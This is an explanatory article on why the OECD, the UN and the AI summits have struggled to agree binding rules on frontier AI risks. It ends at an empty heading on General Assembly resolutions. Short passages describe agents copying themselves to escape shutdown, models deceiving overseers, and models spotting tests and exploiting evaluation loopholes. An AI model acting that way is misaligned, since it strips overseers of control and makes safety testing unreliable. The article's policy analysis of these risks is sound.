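# Why the OECD, the UN and the AI summits have struggled to agree on frontier AI risks

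## What the OECD, the UN and the AI summits can decide

International diplomacy on artificial intelligence (AI) takes place mainly in three forums. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body in which 38 mostly rich countries compare and coordinate their policies. The United Nations (UN) includes almost every state. The AI summits are a series of conferences, each with its own host government, that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Since 2019 governments have adopted many joint texts on AI in these forums, but none requires the companies that build the most capable systems to take specific action on the worst harms those systems could cause. This is partly because of what governments want and partly because of the forums' rules, which differ more than the similar titles of their documents suggest.

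### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents built on them. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer scientific questions, whereas older systems did one job. An agent uses such a model to act, for instance by running code or operating websites, with little human supervision. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary now, so a rule for frontier AI must include a way to determine which models it covers.

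Frontier AI risks are the severe harms that frontier AI models could cause or enable through misuse for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or through loss of human control. For example, a model might coach someone with no laboratory training through work on a dangerous pathogen. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, records that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would give novices this kind of help. According to the report, it is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back. Chemical attacks raise the same concern.

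The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. A criminal group might use an AI agent to find flaws in a hospital's software and write code to exploit them. In one competition, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, but leave open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI.

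Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. For example, an agent might copy itself to outside computers and keep working after its operators have tried to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so the judgement does not account for the AI agent incidents of 2026.

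Diplomatic texts often conflate safety, which means preventing unintended harm from a system, with security, which means protecting against attack, theft and hostile use. It is a safety failure if an agent deletes a company's records while trying to tidy them, and a security failure if a spy steals the file that contains the model. Loss of control falls mostly under safety and biological misuse under security, though some measures, such as testing a model before release, can serve both. The distinction has some importance in diplomacy because a government may be keen on security, which fits with national defence, but much less keen on safety rules that its own companies think will slow them down.

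### Two meanings of "standard"

The OECD describes its AI Principles, formally the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. "Standard" here means a political principle in which governments state how people ought to develop and use the technology. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, produced a similar standard in 2021.

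Engineers use "standard" to mean a technical specification detailed enough that two laboratories following it would run the same test, or that an auditor could go through it line by line. For AI, these come chiefly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work together through experts from national standards bodies, and from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out what an organisation needs to manage its AI systems. Such a specification is voluntary until a law or contract makes it compulsory, after which it may constrain a company much more than a declaration signed by many heads of state.

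The OECD does not write technical standards. Its Recommendation asks governments to promote "consensus-driven global technical standards", which other organisations write. Both principles and standards are needed. A principle that AI systems should be safe does not specify which test a developer should run, how often, or what result should stop a release. A technical standard can specify all of this, but it does not determine whether any government will require developers to follow it.

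### Who decides, and whom the decision binds

Most international texts on AI are soft law, such as recommendations and declarations, which state expectations but are not legally binding. The forums can also produce binding instruments, under conditions that vary widely.

| Instrument | Who takes part | How it passes | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation | 38 members | Mutual agreement; a member may abstain | None; a political commitment |
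| OECD decision | 38 members | Mutual agreement; a member may abstain | Binds members, except abstainers |
| UN General Assembly resolution | 193 states, one vote each | Consensus, or a simple or two-thirds majority | Recommends only, outside the UN's internal affairs |
| UN Security Council decision | 15 states | Nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members | Binds all UN members |
| Treaty | States that choose to join | Signature, then ratification | Binds the states that ratify |
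| Summit declaration | States that the host invites | Each government signs or declines | None |

The OECD's founding treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), requires all members to agree to any binding decision or recommendation, so one objection blocks it. A member that abstains does not block the text, which then applies only to the other members. The Convention therefore does not rule out a binding OECD decision on frontier AI, but the United States would have to agree to it or abstain. If it abstained, the decision would apply to the other 37 members but not to the country with the most important developers. Even a member that votes in favour is not bound until it has completed its own constitutional procedures.

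The OECD seldom uses its power to make binding decisions and mostly issues recommendations. Governments that accept a recommendation, whether or not they are OECD members, are called adherents, and the OECD says they are expected to do their best to implement it. *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI rules by the law firm White & Case, lists 46 adherents to the AI Principles, including non-members such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, but not China or India. It also notes that the Recommendation containing the Principles creates no enforcement powers or penalties. The Principles address companies as well as governments, but whether a company has to comply depends on what its own government has done about them.

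The UN Charter gives every member of the General Assembly one vote, so the United States and China together hold two of 193. The Assembly can discuss almost anything and make recommendations about it. Recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting, while those on most other subjects need a simple majority. But the Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, which means without a vote because no participant objects, according to the UN's guide for student simulations of its debates. Consensus is less than unanimity, since a state can let a text through and then explain its reservations. Any one state can prevent consensus by asking for a vote, even if the other 192 accept the wording.

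There is a practical reason to prefer consensus. A resolution binds nobody, so its effect depends on governments choosing to act on it, and a government that has just lost a vote is less likely to do so. In November 2026, for example, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57 over objections from the United States and the European Union, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported. Russia had proposed the draft, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December, according to a Russian report, CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). (EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while CNews gives 42.) The draft won 58% of the votes for or against, which is enough for a simple majority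 but short of the two-thirds it would have needed in the plenary if the Assembly had treated the subject as one of peace and security. Even if adopted, the resolution would not require the United States to change its policy.

Only the Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member. Under the UN Charter, all members agree to carry out its decisions, and it may order measures ranging from cutting trade and communications to using force. Before using these powers, it must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Nine of its fifteen members must then vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto the decision. A binding duty to test frontier models could therefore pass only if the United States, China and Russia all chose not to veto it. When a veto blocks the Council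 on a matter of peace and security, the General Assembly can take up the matter under the 1950 "Uniting for peace" resolution, but according to the UN it can still only make recommendations. The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures, and a government that considers AI companies a domestic matter could cite that article.

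A group of willing states could start a treaty on frontier AI without the rest of the world or the Security Council. The OECD Convention is an example of how such a treaty works. Twenty governments signed it in December 1960, and each then had to ratify it under its own constitution. It could take effect on 30 September 1961 with only fifteen ratifications, for those fifteen states alone, and any party may leave on twelve months' notice. If the group behind an AI treaty lacked the United States or China, the treaty would bind mostly governments with few frontier developers to regulate. The group would still have to agree on verification, meaning how an outside party would check that states and companies do what they have agreed to do.

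Summit declarations involve the least formal procedure of the three. The host government prepares a text, negotiates it with the governments it has invited, and asks them to sign. No charter sets a voting rule. No government has a formal veto, because the declaration still stands for those who sign it, as happened when the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign at Paris in February 2025. But a host that badly wants certain governments to sign will bargain with them much as if they had a veto.

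### What consensus does to a clause

Suppose a draft contains this sentence: "Developers shall test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release, and shall give the results to an independent inspector." The delegations, which must all accept the text, then negotiate its wording.

One government points out that the document is not legally binding and that "shall" is treaty language, so the chair offers "should". A second government refuses to let outsiders see its companies' secrets, and the drafters remove the inspector. A third has no frontier developer but fears that the burden will fall on its small firms, so the drafters add "as appropriate" and "taking into account national circumstances". The first government then says that its domestic law leaves the timing of tests to companies, and the drafters cut "before release". The governments can all accept the final wording,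 "Governments encourage developers to test their models, as appropriate, taking into account national circumstances."

The new sentence still mentions testing but keeps very little else. It does not say which models it covers or what to test them for, so no developer could violate it. The most serious loss may be the words "before release". Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall these models after release and that their safeguards are easier to remove. Testing such a model after release can still identify the danger, but it is too late to keep the model from people who already have it.

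Sometimes negotiators delete a disputed clause altogether. If one delegation holds that testing is purely a matter for national law, the quickest way to save the other thirty paragraphs is to delete the one on testing. The published document then does not mention the dispute, so readers cannot tell whether governments never raised the subject or dropped it after failing to agree.

Real texts use the same vocabulary. The OECD Recommendation, for example, asks for means of overriding or shutting down a harmful system "as appropriate". Such wording is useful because it lets countries with very different legal systems accept a common text, and it puts a subject on record so that national legislators can later take firmer action. Bengio and colleagues found that most initiatives to manage AI risks were still voluntary, while a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.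 It is hard to say how much earlier non-binding texts contributed to those laws. A majority vote would have protected the original sentence from all this editing, but the governments with the power to enforce it might have voted against it, a problem already seen in the Second Committee.

### Two countries and a few companies

That drawback is hard to accept because most of the advanced models come from companies in two countries, the United States and China. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. According to UN News' *AI explained*, a summary of the preliminary report that the UN's scientific panel on AI issued in July 2026, the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China has about 15%.

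None of these forums can bind the United States or China against its will. The United States is a member of the OECD and can block its decisions, while China is not a member. Both belong to the UN General Assembly, which can outvote them but can only make recommendations. The Security Council could bind both, but each has a veto. A summit host can invite both governments but has no power to compel them.

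A state can set conditions for selling an AI service on its territory even if it has no frontier developer, and a company may prefer to comply if the market is large enough. Few countries have a market that large. According to UN News's report from the panel, many developing countries depend on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt. Their governments typically have one vote each in the General Assembly and no seat on the OECD Council, and at a summit the host decides what place to offer them.

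## 2019 to 2024: the first common principles, from the OECD and UNESCO

The OECD wrote its AI Principles quickly, at a time when few governments had an AI policy. It held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017, and in May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form a group of experts. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society joined, and they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. According to the OECD's background notes to the Recommendation, the committee drew on the group's final document for its own draft, which went through a special meeting in mid-March. Ministers adopted the text on 22 May 2019, about eight months after the experts first met. All 36 OECD members at the time signed up, and an OECD presentation lists six other countries that joined them: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and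 Romania.

### The ten principles

One of the Recommendation's two parts contains five principles for "AI actors", the OECD's term for people and organisations with an active role in the life of an AI system. The term covers both a frontier developer and a hospital that runs the developer's model.

Under Principle 1.1, AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality. Principle 1.2 covers the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, fairness and labour rights. Under Principle 1.3, on transparency, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should get enough information to challenge the result. Principle 1.4 covers robustness, security and safety, and Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for respecting the other four.

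The other part makes five recommendations to governments. They should invest in research and open data (2.1), provide access to data, computing power and networks (2.2), adapt regulation to encourage innovation and competition (2.3), prepare workers for change (2.4), and cooperate internationally, including on technical standards (2.5). Most of this is industrial and labour policy. None of the five recommends that governments license frontier developers or inspect their models. The only mention of testing, in 2.3, is of controlled trials that help new systems get from the laboratory to the market.

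Principle 1.4 bears most directly on frontier AI, and its opening paragraph has changed little since 2019. AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives. They should work properly in normal use, under "foreseeable use or misuse" and in other difficult conditions, without posing "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". (The 2019 version mentioned only safety risks.)

Parts of this principle are quite demanding. Because it covers foreseeable misuse, a developer cannot excuse itself by saying that a criminal broke its terms of use if the misuse was predictable. The Recommendation also defines a system's life to include design, testing and operation as well as release, so the principle covers a model that does damage while its developer is still testing it.

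But the requirement depends on what "unreasonable" means. In negligence cases, courts work out the word's meaning one dispute at a time. No court or other body does this for the Principles. The paragraph also calls for "AI systems" to be safe without specifying who must make them so. In 2019, two further paragraphs of Principle 1.4 called on AI actors to keep traceable records and manage risks systematically, but both are now under Principle 1.5.

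### The G20 version

Trade and digital ministers of the G20 (2019), the group of large rich and developing economies, met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its Recommendation. Every member was present. AI had never before been on the agenda of G20 talks, according to The Japan Times (2019), which also pointed out that China and Russia, both G20 members, had not signed the OECD principles. The ministers nevertheless agreed on a set of "G20 AI Principles" drawn from the Recommendation, and G20 leaders welcomed them in Osaka later that month.

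China and Russia thus accepted at the G20 a text taken from an OECD document that they had not signed. But the G20 ministers committed themselves only to a human-centred approach to AI "guided by" the principles, which they put in an annex and described as non-binding. The episode shows that in 2019 the United States, China and Russia could all agree that AI should be safe, as long as the text did not specify how safe it should be or who would check.

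### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 the OECD changed its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The definition now covers any machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Adding implicit objectives was a sensible change for safety, because a system may pursue something its developer never specified. The definition is also very broad. It describes systems as varying in autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment, but it sets no capability threshold, so it covers a spam filter as well as a frontier model.

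The OECD revised its AI Principles on 3 May 2024. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, compared the versions and found three new provisions. Two concern false or misleading information. The third, in Principle 1.4, is that mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate, to let people override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour". Smaller changes extended Principle 1.2 to intentional misuse and Principle 1.3 to information about a system's capabilities and limitations.

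The OECD (2024) proposed the revision in its *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, and justified the clause on stopping systems by pointing to the discussions at the Bletchley summit about humans losing control over AI systems. Governments had discussed this concern in November 2023, and an OECD text addressed it six months later, which is fast for an organisation that needs the agreement of 38 members. However, the Recommendation does not use the phrase "loss of control". The report's description of the clause leaves out the words "as appropriate", though it was only a paraphrase.

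The phrase "Mechanisms should be in place" again doesn't specify who has to act. It could be the developer, the business that operates the system or the data centre that runs it. Nor does anyone have to test the mechanism, which is a serious gap because the loss-of-control cases that worry researchers are those in which an off switch exists but does not work.

### Who has adhered

Eight of the 46 adherents in December 2023 were not OECD members: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The OECD's overview of the Principles gave the number of adherents as 47 in July 2026, but the count is slightly uncertain. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) described Saudi Arabia, which joined in June 2025, as one of ten non-members. Adding the 38 OECD members makes 48. OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, on the 2024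 revision, had already counted 47 by including the European Union.

China, India and Russia are the large AI powers that have not adhered to the OECD Recommendation, although it invites every non-adherent to join. India does belong to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada and France founded in 2020 for joint research and projects. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, countries must now adhere to the Recommendation before joining GPAI, but this condition applies only to new members.

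### UNESCO's wider agreement

UNESCO reached many of the countries that the OECD had not. Its General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. According to a UNESCO brochure, all 193 member states adopted it "by acclamation", without a formal vote. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reported that China and the United Kingdom were among them. The text is not binding, but UNESCO's head at the time, Audrey Azoulay, said the organisation would ask its members to report regularly on what they had done (UN News, *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

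The 193 states that adopted UNESCO's Recommendation were not the same as the UN's 193 members, because the United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023, but in July 2025 the State Department announced that the country would leave again at the end of December 2026. Of the two texts, the United States has formally agreed only to the OECD's, and China only to UNESCO's.

The UNESCO Recommendation includes safety and security among its aims. A summary by the American Society of International Law lists them with diversity, inclusiveness and sustainability as things that everyone involved in the life of an AI system should ensure. The Recommendation is more direct on human rights, and opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, which means rating citizens by their behaviour. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for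 AI* (2021) reported that UNESCO's members included countries known to use AI for such surveillance.

The passage on surveillance suggests that governments can agree on more than vague wording, since it is specific enough for an outsider to recognise many violations. States that were already violating it accepted it anyway, presumably because they expected no consequences. The civil-society group AlgorithmWatch, in its statement *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, welcomed the language on surveillance and complained that the European Commission's draft AI Act lacked it. The contrast is not so surprising, because legislators who know that courts will apply their words have more reason to fight over each exception.

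### A release decision under the Principles

Suppose a company has trained a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software and writes working attack code for them. Its managers can publish the model's weights (the file that contains the trained model), sell online access to the model, or keep it in-house. The company operates in a country that adheres to the OECD Principles, and the managers want to follow them.

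They can settle several questions from the text. The company is an AI actor, so it cannot leave every responsibility to its customers. It has to consider criminals as well as honest users. It should manage risks in every phase of the model's life, including before release, and keep records of its data, processes and decisions so that it can respond to inquiries. It should also give the public meaningful information about what the model can do.

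The 2024 clause on stopping systems even gives the managers a reason to prefer one form of release over another. They can shut down an online service or cut off a customer, but they cannot decommission copies of the weights on strangers' computers. (A colleague who favours publication could reply that the same revision tells governments to encourage investment in open-source tools.)

The Principles are much less useful when the managers have to decide how much danger is too much, because the only threshold in the text is whether the risk is "unreasonable". One manager may consider the risk unreasonable if the model saves a trained attacker a week of work. Another may answer that defenders can use the same model to fix the flaws first. Both readings are consistent with the Principles, and no number or reference case in the text could settle the disagreement.

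They would also have to choose the tester themselves. The Recommendation lists testing and evaluation as a phase in a system's life, but the company's own staff may do all of it, even if their bonuses depend on the launch. The phases are also "not necessarily sequential", so a company that released a system first and evaluated it later would not clearly depart from the Recommendation's definition.

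The Principles also contain no rule about how hard testers should try to find out what a model can do, or whether they should switch off its safeguards. An afternoon of trials on a practice network might count as systematic risk management, and so might three months of attempts by outside specialists on realistic systems. The difference matters a great deal for cyber capability, because a model that fails with simple instructions may succeed with better tools and more computing time.

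Even if the results are alarming, the principles don't require the company to withhold the model, inform a government or warn the makers of the vulnerable software. If the company releases the model anyway, any consequences have to come from national law. With good records, the managers could probably defend either selling access or keeping the model in-house, and they could even argue for publishing the weights.

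### Do general principles change conduct?

The OECD argued that soft law works through the laws that others build on it, and never claimed that the Principles would decide such cases by themselves. Its 2019 announcement, reproduced in CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20*, cites the OECD Privacy Guidelines, which are not binding but underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. On this view, officials drafting a law look for wording that other countries already accept, so a voluntary text gradually becomes compulsory.

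The definition of an AI system is the best evidence that this is happening with AI. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the OECD's updated version. A shared definition is useful to companies that sell the same product in many countries, which would rather not find out separately in each whether it counts as AI. But a definition determines what a law covers, not what it requires. The AI Act has special duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and EU legislators had to write the threshold for those duties themselves because the OECD definition has none.

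National policies are weaker evidence of the Principles' influence. The OECD's 2024 report counted 41 adherents with a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017, and 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions in a database. Governments supply these entries themselves, and many would surely have written an AI strategy in those years without the OECD's encouragement. Stronger evidence comes from Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye, which reported that their strategies drew on the Principles. The cross-sectoral principles of Israel and the United Kingdom also reflect them.

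As evidence on Principle 1.4, the report cites assessments of automated decisions in the Canadian and Mexican governments, a planned inventory of data in Türkiye, an American memorandum on access to federal data, and laws on self-driving cars in six countries. These may all be worthwhile, but none governs what a developer does before releasing a frontier model. The report still concludes that the evidence "indicates progress" in implementing the principle, a phrase it repeats for one principle after another. In fairness, hardly any country had rules for frontier models in early 2024.

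Peer pressure might make up for some of the vagueness if governments regularly compared their records in public. In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published the technical paper for its OECD.AI Index, which measures national AI capabilities and tracks how far countries have implemented the Recommendation. But the OECD built the Index around the five policy areas for governments, not the five principles for AI actors, so a country can do well through research spending, computing power and training, regardless of what its companies release. Formal reviews are also rare. The committee must next report to the OECD Council by May 2029, five years after the 2024 revision, and at least every ten years after that.

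Critics of the Principles can point to how easily governments agreed. The experts needed four meetings, the G20 adopted the result within three weeks, and UNESCO's members adopted their own text by acclamation. The negotiations would hardly have gone so smoothly if any government had been asked to give something up. The OECD would reply that it kept the Principles general on purpose so that they would last. They did outlast the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022 with fairly modest edits, but that was easy because they never specified a test that the new technology could fail.

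The privacy precedent is a stronger argument, but its main weakness is how slowly the law followed. The OECD adopted the Privacy Guidelines in 1980, and the European Union adopted its first general data protection directive in 1995. At that pace, rules that grew out of the 2019 Principles would arrive in 2034, after many generations of frontier models. The EU moved much faster with the AI Act, though it is hard to say how much the OECD contributed to that speed.

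When the OECD asked adherents, most said the Principles had helped them, above all as a common foundation for national policy. Those that had difficulties mostly said such high-level principles were hard to translate into practical measures. The OECD has since produced an AI Policy Toolkit to help with this. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* explains that officials can use it to search for examples from other countries and adapt them.

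Several adherents also told the OECD that the Principles might not be enough to address AI risks without regulation. One doubted that they were effective against the risks of frontier AI, and wanted more technical standards and better ways to demonstrate that a system is safe. These answers come from a small group, since the report's chart of the main risks of advanced AI is based on only seven respondents. The OECD sent out its questionnaire in December 2023, a month after governments met separately at Bletchley to discuss frontier models.

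## 2023 and 2024: Bletchley, Seoul and the first UN texts

In late 2023 governments began to discuss AI in two separate settings. The United Kingdom, followed by South Korea, invited a small group of states to talk about severe risks from the most capable models. At the UN, all 193 members negotiated texts that dealt mainly with how AI could help countries develop. Both groups wanted AI to be "safe", which at the summits meant above all that a model should not help anyone build a weapon or escape human control. Many governments at the UN were at least as worried about missing out on the technology.

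### The Bletchley Declaration

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The countries included the United States, China, India and Brazil, but only three African states (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). New Zealand joined a year later.

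Unlike the OECD Principles, the Declaration singles out frontier AI. It states that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, covers problems of control as well as misuse, and gives developers of these models "a particularly strong responsibility" for their safety. The United States and China both accepted this description of the danger, a year after the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

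Signing committed the governments to very little, because the Declaration is much more definite about the danger than about the response. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. They agreed to build "respective" policies, which they recognised might differ with national circumstances. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities, but only as far as was appropriate in context.

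A government could have signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 and changed nothing at home for the next year without anyone being able to show that it had broken a commitment. It could have replied that it already had a risk-based policy and that no further action was appropriate yet. The only item with a date was another meeting in 2024. The text also included something for most of the governments present, with a sentence on "pro-innovation" regulation for those that feared for their companies and one on capacity-building for developing countries.

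Still, the United States or China might well have refused to sign a draft with compulsory testing, and a joint description of the danger is a reasonable first step for governments that distrust each other. Bletchley also had practical results. The United States and the United Kingdom each announced an AI safety institute there, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. An international panel of experts began work on a scientific report about frontier AI.

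### Seoul and the promise of thresholds

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Only ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). China was not among them. As CSIS explains, the hosts invited it only to the ministerial meeting, as the British had at Bletchley.

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, made the most demanding promises at Seoul, and no government promised anything so specific there or at Bletchley. According to the UK Government, each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models and at what point severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". A company that could not keep the risks below that threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

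Letting each company set its own threshold and judge whether its safeguards are good enough weakens this promise. Companies take advice from their home governments only "as appropriate". A company eager to release a model could set the threshold high, or overrate its safeguards, and still claim to have kept its word.

Many companies did at least write the documents. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American non-profit that tests AI models, includes frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Korean company Naver. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined the commitments by February 2025, and Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Some of the companies had a framework before Seoul, so not all of this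 resulted from the summit. But outsiders can now compare a company's actions with its stated plans, which they could not do with the Bletchley Declaration.

On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). It comes closer than the Bletchley Declaration to defining the dangers. The severe risks it describes include models that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without explicit human approval. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. The UK Government described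 this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

A usable threshold needs much more detail than the ministers wrote. For biological weapons, it might state that a model crosses the threshold if novices who use it complete some fixed share of the steps in a laboratory procedure, compared with novices who have only the internet. Governments would have to agree on the procedure, the share, how much help the novices may get, and what a developer must do once its model crosses the threshold. The Seoul statement specifies none of this, and "meaningfully" is as open to interpretation as "unreasonable" is in the OECD Principles. The Paris statement of February 2025 did not contain any thresholds either.

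China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the ministers' statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The Independent also reported that China had not signed. Brazil and Ireland, which had accepted the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list of ministers, while Mexico and New Zealand were new.

China's reasons are unclear. Its absence from the leaders' session does not explain much, because the same thing had happened at Bletchley and China signed there. The content of the statement may be a better explanation, though this is a guess. The ministers recognised an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" for frontier models developed in their own countries. Such a sentence costs nothing to a country with no frontier developers, but China has several. (The United States had even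 more of them, and signed.)

### The International AI Safety Report

Work on the scientific report that began at Bletchley continues under its chair, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who did some of the basic research behind today's models. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025.

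Thirty countries each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, as did the OECD, the EU and the UN. China's member came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the US member from the Department of Commerce. Altogether, 96 experts contributed. The panel comments on drafts, but the independent writers decide the final text, and the report makes no policy recommendations. Nominating a member does not commit a government to the conclusions. Officials and scientists from rival countries can therefore review the same evidence without first agreeing on what to do about it.

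The 2025 edition found broad agreement that the AI of the time could not cause a loss of control. Experts disagreed widely about the next several years, with some considering a loss of control implausible and others considering it likely. Bengio described the resulting problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early, on thin evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary, but governments that wait for strong evidence may have no time to prepare if capabilities jump suddenly. Two governments could accept every finding in the report and still disagree about whether to regulate, depending on which mistake they fear more.

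In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues report that it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build on Seoul, because a threshold is only useful if tests can reliably show whether a model has crossed it.

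The 2026 edition is also narrower. The 2025 edition had a chapter on the "global AI R&D divide", the concentration of AI research and development in a few Western countries and China. It attributed much of this divide to most poorer countries having far less access to computing power. The new edition drops this chapter and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The narrower scope was meant to focus the report on frontier risks, where the evidence is least certain, and to complement the work of the UN's new scientific panel. That is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves the summits' report with less to offer governments whose main complaint is unequal access.

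The United States has stopped supporting the *International AI Safety Report*. An October 2025 update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still listed panel members from 30 countries. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries nominated someone to the panel for the February 2026 edition, and the United States is the only country from the 2025 list that is missing. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. He did not give a reason, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a question. The government may have disliked the content, or the decision may have been part of a wider retreat from international bodies, since the United States also left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026.

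The report does not depend on American support, and American academics still helped to write it. The loss is mostly diplomatic, because a British or Indian official can no longer point out to an American counterpart, as they could in 2025, that Washington has its own representative on the panel.

### The network of safety institutes

Cooperation between the safety institutes has held up better. At Seoul, the leaders of the same ten countries and the EU also issued a statement of intent on the science of AI safety, commending the creation of government-backed institutes and calling for them to work together (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The nine countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea,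 the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither China nor India belongs to the network.

In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. In a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK Government explained the new name by saying that the network's priorities had evolved and that the science had to keep pace with the technology. In *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, Hersey and Yoo (2025) described the change as part of a trend. The British institute had already become the AI Security Institute (AISI). Perhaps the new name made it easier for the United States to stay, though this explanation appears in neither source. The United States was still a member in 2026, after it had stopped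 backing the scientific report.

The network's work is practical. Its members met in Seoul in 2026, around the time they finished their first guidance on best practice, as described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside organisations that test models, and covers how to decide what a test is for, make results comparable, keep records, and draw out the most a model can do (capability elicitation).

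The OECD Principles have no rule on how hard testers should try, and this guidance begins to fill that gap. Without a common method, two laboratories could give the same model the same hacking task and reach opposite conclusions in good faith, because one allowed a single attempt and the other a hundred.

Members have also published papers on questions they have yet to settle. Singapore's institute asked how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible about a test, except for details that would help an attacker. The French institute advised evaluators with little time or money to start by identifying the decision a test would inform. Members plan to focus especially on testing agents next.

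None of this gives evaluators the right to enter a laboratory or establishes which test results should block a release. Governments have not yet agreed to require testing of frontier models, but their institutes are developing methods that could be used if they do.

### Two resolutions at the General Assembly

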